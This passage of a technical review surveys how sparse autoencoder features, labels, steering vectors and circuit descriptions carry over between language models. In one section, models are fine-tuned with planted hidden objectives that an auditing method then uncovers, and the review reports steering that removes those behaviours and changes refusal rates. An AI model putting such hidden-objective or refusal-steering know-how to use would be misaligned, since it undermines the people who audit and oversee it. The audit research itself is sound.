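Dividing each model's activations by their length ‖aₘ‖ gives the models equal weight. Suppose there are two models and three features, and only one feature can be active. The first model's activations are (6, 8, 0) and the second's are (0, 300, 400). They add up to (6, 308, 400), so the third feature is selected, though the first model doesn't use it. Dividing by the lengths, 10 and 500, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). These add up to (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the second feature, which both models use, is selected instead. The real models need this correction because their typical activations differ in size by a factor of about a thousand. Without it, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total.

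Training also links the models in two other ways. Each decoder has to reconstruct its model's activations from the other models' feature activations as well as from that model's own. Half of the time, one randomly selected model determines which features are used for all the models, so that each model learns to select features well when it runs alone.

Ognev and colleagues compared the designs with each model running alone:

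| Method | Variance explained | Median correlation of a feature's activations between models |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, best match found afterwards | 83% | 0.45 |
| Universal SAE | 76% | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 61% | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 80% | 0.79 |

SharedSAE's correlation is slightly higher than the 0.77 between two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different random starts. Sharing a dictionary thus removed most of the disagreement that comes from training SAEs separately, but it lowered explained variance by about 3 percentage points.

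The two zeros exaggerate how badly the older designs did. Ognev and colleagues had to adapt both designs to language models, and they took these correlations from shorter training runs than the reconstruction figures. In SPARC, Gemma alone used about 7,700 features while OLMo used about 31,000, and the many rarely active features pulled the median down. On the features Gemma did use, SPARC's correlations with Gemma were 0.74 to 0.77. When all the models shared one selection of features, SPARC's median was 0.94. That figure would mislead anyone who wanted to examine one model at a time, because sharing a selection forces each feature to be active on the same texts in every model.

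The agreement SharedSAE finds between models comes partly from its training, which rewards agreement. This is fine if the aim is a common set of labels, but it means the 0.79 doesn't measure how alike the models already were. The agreement held up on Wikipedia text, which the dictionary wasn't trained on, with a median correlation of 0.72.

SharedSAE's advantage over matching looks smaller in another of Ognev and colleagues' tests. For each of ten content categories, they found the five features in each model that best detected it. They then measured how precisely the same features, or their matches, detected that category in the other models. SharedSAE's features kept all their precision, while matched features from separate SAEs kept 97% overall but only 78% in the worst category. For features that clearly detect a broad category, matching after training may work nearly as well.

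### Four scores for a label

Activation correlations don't involve labels, so Ognev and colleagues also scored the labels themselves. They used FADE, a framework by Puri and other researchers that gives each label four scores:

- **Clarity** measures whether the label is specific and unambiguous enough to identify the feature.
- **Responsiveness** measures whether the feature's activations correspond to the property in the label. A feature labelled "legal terms" should be more active on legal terms than on other text.
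- **Purity** measures whether the label sets the feature apart from unrelated activations. If the "legal terms" feature is also active on recipes, its purity is low.
- **Faithfulness** measures whether changing the feature changes the model's output in the way the label says.

They sampled 100 features, from very common to rare, and labelled them in two ways. A shared label came from the texts that ranked highest in the models' combined vote. Each single-model label came from one model's top texts, which gave four labels per feature. A label counted as clear if its clarity was at least 0.9.

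| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared labels, scored only in models where they were clear | 0.979 | 0.642 | 0.463 | 0.281 | 10.6% of label–model pairs |
| Shared labels that were clear in at least one model, scored across models | 0.850 | 0.569 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 17.2% of features |
| Each feature's clearest single-model label, scored across models | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.422 | 0.205 | 30.0% of features |
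| Separate SAEs, scored in their own model | 0.954–0.975 | 0.558–0.625 | 0.373–0.451 | 0.320–0.414 | 4.1–10.2% |

The drop in clarity from 0.979 to 0.850 is the main evidence on how well the labels transfer, but part of it may not be caused by moving between models. The filter removed everything below 0.9, so the first score could not have been lower than that. Labels selected for a high score also tend to score lower on any second test, even in the same model.

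However, the average of 0.850 obscures some larger failures. If 17.2% of features had a label that was clear in at least one model, and 10.6% of all label–model pairs were clear, then such a label was clear in about 2.5 of the four models on average. The 0.850 appears to include those clear pairs, in which case the remaining pairs averaged only about 0.64.

The single-model labels are closer to real copying, because the labelling model was given texts from only one of the models. Their clarity of 0.894 across models is encouraging, but each feature had four candidate labels, and the score covers only the 30% of features where one of the four was clear.

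Most features had no clear label to copy. The separate SAEs did no better, so the problem is mostly the automatic labelling or the features themselves, not the shared dictionary. Still, keeping only the clear shared labels would leave about one feature in six with a label.

Without the filter, shared labels' scores correlated strongly between models for clarity (0.929), responsiveness (0.919) and purity (0.919). A label that is poor on these measures in one model is usually poor in the others too, so checking labels in the source model would catch many of the bad ones. The correlation for faithfulness was only 0.371, because a label can describe the same texts in two models without predicting the same effect on their outputs.

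Some of the single-model labels show what agreement and disagreement look like:

| Feature | Label from Qwen3 | Label from Llama 3.2 | Label from Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2317 | four-year term or similar duration | the same as for Qwen3 | year term election context |
| 14390 | possessive form | possessive 's or whose | word-initial uppercase fragment |
| 17068 | marijuana or drug-related terms | marijuana or drug | marijuana or drug |
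| 20781 | word-initial uppercase fragment | class or gourmet | word-initial uppercase fragment |

Feature 14390 might really work differently in Gemma, or the labelling model might have latched on to something incidental in Gemma's top texts.

In another test, Ognev and colleagues labeled 90 features separately for each of four models, using that model's top texts, and then compared the labels. For 88 features, all four labels described the same concept. This is far better than the FADE results would suggest, but the team had drawn most of these features from a pool selected for wide use across models and well-correlated activations. The result shows what is possible for features that pass a strict test of sharedness, but it doesn't measure how often a typical label transfers.

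### Attaching a new model to the frozen dictionary

A shared dictionary would save little work if it had to be retrained for every new model. Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder, a decoder and biases for the new model. For each text, the original models together determine which features to use, and the new components are trained to reconstruct the new model's activations from those features. Half of the time, the features are selected using the new model alone.

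One test left out each of the four models in turn, trained the shared dictionary on the other three, and then attached the fourth. Running alone, the attached models explained 98% as much variance on average as their own separate SAEs. Hunyuan-1.8B, whose developer had no model in the original set, and the chat-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B matched their own SAEs. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its attention layers with a different mechanism, reached 97%, but only about 43% when it wasn't trained to choose features alone.

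The team also tried two ways of attaching a new model that require less compute. Linear alignment, the approach used in *Atlas-Alignment*, maps the new model's activations into the space of one of the original models and uses that model's encoder. Decoder-only attachment uses the original models to determine the features and fits only a decoder for the new model.

| Way of attaching | Variance explained, relative to own SAE: Gemma 3 1B | Variance explained, relative to own SAE: Qwen3.5-2B | Correlation with the original models: Gemma 3 1B | Correlation with the original models: Qwen3.5-2B |
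|---|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder and decoder | 98% | 97% | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Linear alignment | 69% | 67% | 0.722 | 0.757 |
| Decoder only | 80% | 88% | – | – |

Linear alignment loses about a third of the explained variance, but its correlations are nearly as high. Correlation matters more for copying labels, because a label describes when a feature is active, not how well the whole dictionary reconstructs the model. The simpler method may therefore be good enough for labels, at least once a shared dictionary exists. These figures are for a ridge map, which did better here than the Procrustes map that Puri and colleagues favoured.

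Ognev and colleagues did not report the four label scores for any attached model. They examined six features with known meanings, such as positive appraisal and hedging words like "perhaps", and found that these features were active on much the same passages in three attached models as in the original four. This is good evidence for those six features, but for the rest of the dictionary, the claim that attached models inherit the labels depends on reconstruction and correlation. All the models were small, the text was English, and the main results come from one layer in each model.

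### A common space instead of a common dictionary

In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026), Kim and colleagues move the shared part one step earlier by training a common space with 3,072 dimensions. Each model has a linear map into the space and another back out, and all the models share two small networks. The training makes each model's activations recoverable from the common space and places different models' activations for the same text close together. They built the space from versions of Llama, Qwen, SmolLM2 and Falcon, froze it, and then attached OLMo-2-7B by training only OLMo's two maps.

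One SAE trained in the common space then works for every attached model. It has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Given the same text, two models typically share about 24 of their 32 active features, while by chance they would share almost none. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, which was attached after the SAE was trained.

The shared SAE is more convenient but less accurate. When Kim and colleagues replaced a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstruction, next-token loss rose two to six times as much as it did with an SAE trained for that model. They describe the shared SAE as keeping 94 to 99% of the usefulness, but 0% on that scale is a model with its activations set to zero, which is easy to beat.

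They did not score any labels. Their two example features, for cardinal numbers and nationalities, are convincing, but they chose both from the features whose top texts overlapped most between models. The best evidence about meaning comes from probes for nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment, where the right answers are known. Probes trained on the four original models worked nearly as well on OLMo. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues translated OLMo's activations so that a verbalizer made for Qwen2.5-7B could describe them, then used a classifier to identify the property from each description. Its overall accuracy was 85%, but it recognised sentiment in only 6% of cases, compared with at least 86% for each of the other eight properties.

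Many models can't be included in a shared dictionary. Before training one, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama-3.2-3B and checked how often it picked out the right text from 4,096. Four candidates scored about 99%. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) scored below 5% and were rejected.

The rejected models don't necessarily have different features. One kind of linear map failed at one depth in the screen, and another way of attaching the same models might succeed. SharedSAE included a smaller Gemma 3 model without difficulty, using trained encoders and a later layer. However, the good results for this interface come from models selected for being easy to align.

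### Features that only the new model has

All these methods describe a new model using a dictionary of features built for other models. If the new model has learned something the others have not, the dictionary has no feature for it, and so no label. The dictionary will either leave that part of the activations unexplained or approximate it with features that mean something else. Approximating it is worse, because the result looks like an ordinary description. The neural network made a similar mistake when it labeled unfamiliar *E. coli* proteins as histidine kinases.

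On a sample of 20,000 tokens, 1,397 of SharedSAE's features appeared to belong to a single model. With five times as much text, most of these turned out to be shared or too rare to classify. After further checks, Ognev and colleagues found just 24 features, 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in only one model. This count may understate the differences between models, because the training favours features that help to reconstruct several of them. A property unique to one model is likely to end up in the 20% of variance that the dictionary doesn't explain.

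Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, published in July, examine that unexplained part directly. They used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features, which they call an atlas, on every model except Mistral, and another on every model except Qwen. The four models used for training are the panel. To attach the fifth, they run the panel on a text, take the resulting feature activations z, and fit a linear decoder D that predicts the new model's activations h:

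ĥ = D z

| Model | Unexplained variance as a panel member | Unexplained variance when held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31–0.32 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.38 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.41 | – |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Holding a model out of the panel raised its unexplained variance by 0.20 to 0.24. The effect on Qwen's next-token predictions was much larger. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction disturbed them about seven times as much when Qwen was held out as when it was included.

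z comes entirely from the panel, so the new model has no effect on which features are active. If the panel's feature for legal terms is active on a sentence, the atlas will report it for the new model too, even if the new model did not detect the legal term. The decoder only describes how the new model's activations usually change when the panel's feature is active. These links still carry some meaning, because when Wu and Che added the directions for ten refusal-related atlas features to the held-out models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, with no refusals of harmless requests.

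For whatever the atlas misses, they calculate the residual

r = h − D z

and train a second, smaller SAE on it. They call this the residual channel. An auditor can use the atlas's existing labels for the familiar part of a model and concentrate new work on the residual.

To test it, Wu and Che fine-tuned the held-out models to pursue hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse or defending the ancient theory that planets move on epicycles. They then ranked the residual features by how much more active they were on texts that showed the objective than on ordinary ones. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. For Mistral, they also trained an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder. The best such feature ranked 12th on average in the SAE and 9th in the crosscoder. When they pushed the model's activations against the top six residual directions,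 the planted behaviour disappeared.

The comparison somewhat favours the residual channel. Its SAE was trained on a few hundred transcripts, many of which showed the planted behaviour, while the other two methods were trained on 400 million tokens. The researchers also knew which prompts would bring out the objective, and a real auditor might not. Even so, the test shows that a feature absent from the atlas can be found in what the atlas fails to explain.

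However, a feature in the residual isn't necessarily unique to the new model. The atlas leaves 31 to 53% of the variance unexplained even for the panel's own models, so the residual will also contain features that all five models share but the atlas omits. Whether a feature looks unusual also depends on the panel. In Qwen's residual, Wu and Che found a group of features for emergency powers, media suspensions and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Steering against them reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. They note that all four panel models were trained in the West, and that an atlas built from closer relatives of Qwen might have included these features.

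Residual features have no labels to inherit, so someone has to write and test a label for each one. On ordinary web text, the residual SAE had 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen.

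## Do matched features have the same effect on the output?

A feature label can describe what the feature responds to, such as "legal terms and court case references", or what it does to the output, such as "makes the model write in legal language". The first doesn't imply the second. Automatic pipelines usually write labels from activating texts, and most matching methods compare activations or directions, so neither step tests the feature's effect on the output. Effects may also transfer less well than responses, since the faithfulness scores of SharedSAE's labels agreed far less between models than the labels' other scores did.

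### How to test an effect

Researchers test effects by changing a feature and watching the output. Suppose the model's activations at some token are x, and a feature with direction d has activation f there. The two usual changes are

ablation: x′ = x − f d

steering: x′ = x + a d

Ablation removes the feature's contribution and runs the later layers on what remains. If a "legal terms" feature helps the model predict legal vocabulary, removing it should make words like "plaintiff" less likely. Steering adds the feature's direction and should make those words more likely. The researcher can do this on any text and chooses the strength a.

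Ablation can miss a feature's role if other features compensate for its removal. Steering shows what a direction can cause, but a large value of a can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

An SAE stores the two sides of a feature separately. A row of the encoder determines when the feature is active, and a column of the decoder determines what it adds. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the best direction for detecting a concept is generally not the best one for producing it. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For truthfulness, let m be the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones, and let S describe how much the activations vary within each group. They tested the directions

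w = (S + λI)⁻¹ m

for many values of λ. When λ is large, w points along m. When λ is smaller, w avoids directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which makes it a better detector.

In all three models and for both concepts, steering worked best at a larger λ than detection did. When both disturbed unrelated text equally, the best truthfulness detector shifted the model's preference towards true answers only 21 to 64% as much as m did. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as m.

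### One model, two dictionaries

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched features have the same effect when the model itself stays the same. Li trained SAEs with different random seeds on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and paired their features one to one by decoder direction. For each pair, Li ablated one feature, then separately ablated its match, and recorded the changes δ and δ′ in the model's final output on 500 images. The output error is

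Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if this is at most 0.25, meaning the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. For example, a match that produces the same change at half the strength would just pass.

| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Strong matches | Pairs that passed | Strong matches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 79% |
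| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 89% |

In a strong match, both the decoder directions and the encoder rows have a cosine above 0.7. No weaker match passed in these three settings, and neither did any pair when Li shuffled the matches. But about four in ten strong matches failed at layer 6 of DINOv2, so high cosines there are not a reliable sign that two features have the same effect.

The rise from 12% to 70% between the two DINOv2 layers overstates the influence of depth, because the SAEs for the later layer were half the size. With 6,144 features at both layers, the share rose from 12% to 41%. The layer 6 SAEs also had unusually many features active at once, so depth may not explain all of the remaining difference.

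Most of the failing pairs already differed in what they added at the layer itself. The same error, measured there instead of at the output, is

1 + r² − 2 r c ρ

where c is the cosine of the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of the two features' activations across the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features are equally strong and both cosines are 0.9. Each looks like a good match on its own, but the error is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which is too high. For two equally strong features, c × ρ has to be at least 0.875. The minimum cosine of 0.7 that researchers have used to count shared features is much too lenient for this purpose.

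This faster calculation predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs. It took about 0.01 seconds per pair at layer 6, compared with 1.1 seconds for running the later layers. One pair it got wrong had an error of only 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, on images that Li had not used to find the pair.

Feature splitting doesn't explain many of the failures. Li also tried replacing each feature with a weighted combination of features from the other SAE, but even the best setting raised the number of passing pairs only from 1,790 to 1,852.

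To check whether features that pass also keep their meaning, Li named each feature after the type of object it was mostly active on. Over 90% of the features had no clear name, which left too few named features for a proper comparison. But among the 30 failing pairs in which both features had a name, the two names matched in 29. A label based on activating images would have looked right for both features in those 29 pairs, although their effects differed.

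Features with the same label can also have different effects in language models. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word, so their labels are in little doubt. They compared 627 pairs of features for the same word in two Gemma models. One feature in each pair came from Google's Gemma Scope SAEs and the other from SAEs trained with the BatchTopK rule. Removing the BatchTopK feature tended to disturb the later layers more than removing the Gemma Scope feature.

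They also checked how far the word fell in the model's ranking of possible next words, read off at the same layer. In Gemma 3 1B, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 91% of the Gemma Scope features and 68% of the BatchTopK features. So the label "the word 'court'" could be true of two features in the same model even if one matters much more than the other. Cho and colleagues report a larger contrast with SAEs for Llama models, where the figure was 96 to 98%, but in that comparison both the SAEs and the models differed.

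### One base model, six reward models

Fine-tuning can change a feature's effect even if the feature still responds to the same thing. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it to give better ones. They tend to give higher scores to answers with headings, lists and bold text, even when the content is wrong.

Sun and colleagues' six main reward models all descend from Llama 3.1 8B. An SAE for the base model therefore works reasonably well in the early layers of all six, and each feature has the same number in every model, so no matching is needed. To find the formatting features, they wrote 500 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting. They then set to zero the ten features that the formatting activated most strongly and consistently.

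They then checked how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one in the easy comparisons, worse formatting in the hard ones, and the same formatting in the normal ones. The table shows the average results for five of the models, first with ten features chosen separately for each model and then with the ten chosen for a sixth model, Skywork.

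| Features set to zero | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 74.0% | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| The model's own | 82.8% | 72.9% | 52.9% | 69.6% |
| Skywork's | 70.2% | 70.4% | 58.1% | 66.2% |

Removing the borrowed features improved accuracy on the hard comparisons in all five models, so in that sense the features transferred. But accuracy on the easy comparisons fell by 18 percentage points instead of 5, and overall accuracy fell instead of staying level.

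Removing Skywork's features from Skywork itself lowered accuracy by only 5 points on the easy comparisons and less than 1 on the normal ones, so they aren't unusually disruptive in general. Much of the extra damage came from one model, Tulu, whose accuracy fell from 92% to 54% on the easy comparisons and from 74% to 63% on the normal ones, where formatting should make no difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models share these features but rely on them to different degrees when scoring an answer. Tulu may, for example, use them to judge whether an answer is clear and well organised.

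Even the part of a label that describes what activates the feature can be poor here. One of the features activates on the asterisks that mark bold text, but its automatic label is "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts".

### Helpful and harmful features in medical models

Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, compared the effects of features in RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne, three models that write reports on chest X-rays. They trained SAEs for each model and ablated about 500 candidate features per layer, one at a time. For each feature, they counted how many findings the model invented, missed, put in the wrong place or gave the wrong severity. More errors after ablation meant the feature had been helping, and fewer meant it had been doing harm.

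To compare two models, they took up to 100 top features of each kind and sorted them by the type of error each one mainly affected. If p and q are the shares of the two models' features that fall under each error type, the overlap is

Σ min(p, q) / Σ max(p, q)

where the sums run over the four types. The overlap was 65 to 75% for helpful features and 41 to 58% for harmful ones.

The researchers did not match individual features, so these percentages don't mean that the models had 65 to 75% of their helpful features in common. With only four error types, quite different profiles can overlap a lot. If one model's features were spread evenly over the types and the other's were split 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the overlap would be 67%. The researchers also picked features from each error type in turn, which makes the profiles more alike.

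The gap between helpful and harmful features is more informative, since the same procedure produced both figures. The gap is clear for two of the three pairs of models, but for RadVLM and CheXOne, both built on Qwen models, the confidence intervals overlap.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest an explanation for the gap, based on the texts that activated some of RadVLM's features. The helpful features tended to activate on good reporting habits, such as stating explicitly that there is no collapsed lung, which any model trained on radiology reports might learn. The harmful ones activated on stock phrases that each model may have picked up in its own way. If this is right, copied labels would be least reliable for the features that cause errors, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to find.

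One RadVLM feature was most active on phrases like "left pleural effusion with associated left basilar atelectasis". Without it, the model missed 0.09 fewer findings per report and invented 0.14 more, although we might expect from such phrases that it would miss more. With only 100 X-rays, these are differences of 9 and 14 errors, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

### Steering vectors between model families

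A steering vector is a direction that researchers compute from examples of a concept or behaviour. They know its intended effect in advance, so it allows a cleaner test of whether effects transfer than an SAE feature does.

Much of the work in 2025 stayed within model families. Chen and colleagues transferred vectors for answering in a given language between two sizes of Gemma 2. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that vectors moved between sizes of Llama 3 or GPT-2 mostly had similar effects to the originals. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) moves vectors from smaller to larger models in the same family.

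To test transfer between families, Sadeghi and Becker fitted ridge maps between their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on ordinary text, then carried over both the detectors and the steering directions, which require different maps. If M translates source activations into the target's space, a steering direction d becomes M d. A detector w has to score the target's activations, so it uses the map N from the target's space back to the source's and becomes Nᵀw. A transferred SAE uses N for its encoder and M for its decoder.

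The table shows how well the carried directions worked, as a share of what the target model's own directions achieved. For detectors, it counts only performance above chance.

| Concept | Detection kept | Steering effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 81–91% | 44–93% |
| Questions the model can't answer | 89–96% | 30–79% |

No carried direction failed completely. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering kept a smaller percentage of its effect than detection did in 11 of 12 cases. However, the target models' own detectors were nearly perfect, which pushes the detection percentages towards 100%. On a scale without this ceiling, detection kept 65 to 79%, which was more than steering kept in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than ordinary text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. Under the rules Sadeghi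 and Becker set in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive, so the evidence that effects transfer less well between families than responses do is only suggestive.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, had more success when they defined directions by their effects from the start. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, averaged over many texts. They used 17 language models from five families, fitting a rotation between two models at a time on 6,000 words and testing it on 300 others.

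The test covered side effects on other words as well as the effect on the target word. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy", and raise it more than that of "carburetor". Across about 2,500 other words, the side effects of the carried direction had a rank correlation with those of the model's own direction of 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late layers. Rotations fitted on shuffled words gave no positive correlation.

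So effects on individual words carry over between language model families, at least approximately. But Murphy and Brostow never matched features by their activations, so their results don't show that features matched that way will have the same effect. They also found image models, including DINOv2, whose activations aligned with those of language models but whose effects did not appear to align.

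### Same structure, different function

Genes can also keep their structure while their function changes, as sometimes happens with paralogs. The protein misannotated as o-succinylbenzoate synthase still matched that family's model, although it lacked a lysine that the reaction needs. A sequence search would rate such proteins as excellent matches, and a comparison of activating images would do the same for some of Li's failing pairs.

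The comparison is less exact for the reward models. Losing an active-site amino acid changes the protein itself, but a formatting feature can have a different effect in Tulu even if the feature is unchanged, because the later layers use it differently. That is closer to η-crystallin, whose function depends on the tissue it is in.

A label tested only on activating texts is therefore safer to copy as a claim about what activates the feature than as a claim about its effect on the output. "Active on bold text" may well be true in every model descended from Llama 3.1 8B, but "can be removed without harming the scores" was true of Skywork and false of Tulu. Claims about effects are much easier to check for a feature than for a gene. Rembeza and Engqvist had to make each protein first, and could test only about half of them. An ablation needs only the target model, some suitable texts and, in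 Li's experiments, about a second of computing time.

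## Can the description of a circuit be copied?

A circuit description lists the circuit's components, the connections between them, and each component's role. The components can be SAE features, but most circuit studies use larger parts of the model, namely attention heads and MLP blocks. Unlike attention heads, MLP blocks process each token's activations separately.

The standard example is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) summarises the circuit that earlier researchers found for this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, helped by previous-token heads, which look one token back, and induction heads, which look for earlier repetitions. S-inhibition heads lower the score of the repeated name, and name-mover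 heads in the late layers copy the other name to the output.

The list of components can't be used unchanged in another model. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the order of the heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 of layer 3 can do different jobs in two training runs on the same data. The components of two circuits might still perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar point in training, interact with other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the weights or activations. Trott looked for previous-token heads in nine training runs of each of four small Pythia models. These heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps in all four models, but their depth varied much more.

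*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports something similar for indirect object identification. Individual components changed between model sizes and during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. A description like "suppress the repeated name and copy the other one" might therefore carry over even if researchers have to find every component again.

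### Circuit faithfulness

Researchers judge a circuit by how much of the model's behaviour survives when only the circuit is kept intact. This is its faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m measures performance on the task, for example by how far the score of "Mary" exceeds that of "John". m(M) is the whole model's performance. For m(∅), every component gets the activations it would have on a corrupted prompt, in which the names are changed so that the answer is different. For m(C), the circuit's components keep their normal activations and all the others get the corrupted ones. If "Mary" leads by 4 points in the whole model, by 0 with everything corrupted and by 3 with only the circuit intact, the faithfulness is 0.75. It can exceed 1 if the components outside the circuit lower the model's performance.

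Researchers usually find a circuit through attribution, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effects of corrupting each component, all at once. Measuring these effects directly would take a separate run for each component. Each component gets an importance score, and the circuit consists of the highest-scoring ones.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one's

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, published in April, try to avoid attribution on the larger model. Their method, DFA, has five steps:

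1. Compute the importance scores s for one task in the small model. Llama 3 1B has 528 attention heads and MLP blocks, so s is a list of 528 numbers.
2. Multiply s by a matrix W, which has a row for each component of the small model and a column for each component of the large one. The result, t = sW, is a predicted score for each large-model component. For the 700 components of the 3B model, W has 369,600 entries.
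3. Turn each predicted score into a number between 0 and 1, m = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). These numbers form a soft mask, which says how far to keep each component intact.
4. Run the large model with a mixture of normal and corrupted activations in each component, A = m × A(normal) + (1 − m) × A(corrupted).
5. Adjust W to reduce the loss, which is KL(P, P′) + λ × (average of m).

P and P′ are the model's predictions with normal and mixed activations, and KL measures how much they differ. This part of the loss rewards masks that preserve the model's behaviour. The other part penalises large masks, since otherwise the method could keep every component intact.

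Suppose the small model has two components with scores (2, −1), and the rows of W are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 2, 1). The predicted scores for the three components of the large model are (2, −2, −3), and the mask is (0.88, 0.12, 0.05). The first component keeps most of its normal activation and the other two lose nearly all of theirs.

Training W takes many runs of the large model, but once W is trained, Shao and colleagues can predict the circuit for a new task from the small model's scores alone. They tested this by training W on all but one of six tasks and predicting the circuit for the one left out. The table gives the results for transfer from the 1B to the 3B Llama 3 model. Each score in the table is the area under a curve that plots faithfulness against the share of components kept.

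| Task | Random W | Attribution on the 3B model | DFA, task unseen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Multiple choice from context | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

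### How a copied circuit can beat the "upper bound"

Shao and colleagues label attribution on the large model an upper bound, but DFA scores higher on average. This can happen because attribution only estimates which components matter, so a better circuit may exist. DFA's whole advantage comes from addition and subtraction, where attribution's circuits were hardly better than random ones. On the other four tasks, DFA averages 0.41 and attribution 0.44.

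Shao and colleagues suggest that attribution gives cleaner results in small models, which DFA then passes on to the large one, but their own figures fit this poorly. Attribution averaged 0.38 on the 3B model but 0.73 on the 8B model, and only 0.31 on the 1B model in a test of transfer in the opposite direction. A likelier reason for DFA's results is that it trains W on the large model's behaviour under partial corruption, which is close to what the score measures. When the researchers instead trained W to reproduce the large model's attribution scores, the average for unseen tasks was 0.31.

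The small model's circuit does contribute something, since scrambling its importance scores lowered the average from 0.44 to about 0.30. Shuffling the columns of W, so that each prediction went to the wrong component, lowered it to 0.27. For indirect object identification, however, scrambling the scores made little difference (0.28 instead of 0.31).

### Larger gaps and other families

The 1B and 3B models turned out to be a favourable pair. These are the averages for other pairs, again for tasks that W had not seen:

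| Model pair | Attribution on the larger model | DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2, small to large | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Random alignment scores 0.25 or 0.26, so the Qwen circuits are only slightly better than random, and the circuits for GPT-2 medium are worse. DFA scored about the same for the 8B Llama model as for the 3B model, but attribution did far better, so there was little reason to copy.

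The GPT-2 results for indirect object identification are the most discouraging, because researchers first worked out the circuit for this task in GPT-2. Attribution scored 1.42 on GPT-2 medium and 1.30 on GPT-2 large. DFA scored 0.25 on both, the same as random alignment. Even when Shao and colleagues trained W on this task, the score was at most 0.30.

Each pair of models in these experiments comes from a single family, so the experiments don't directly test whether a circuit description can be copied from Llama to Qwen. DFA also predicts only which components matter. It leaves out their connections and roles, which make up most of a circuit description.

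### One task in three models from different pipelines

Xu tested the roles themselves in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through 8 of its 64 subnetworks per layer. In each model, Xu looked for heads whose attention fits one of the roles in the GPT-2 circuit, such as heads that attend to the previous token. Xu then replaced each group's outputs with their averages and measured the change in accuracy on indirect object identification, in percentage points:

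| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
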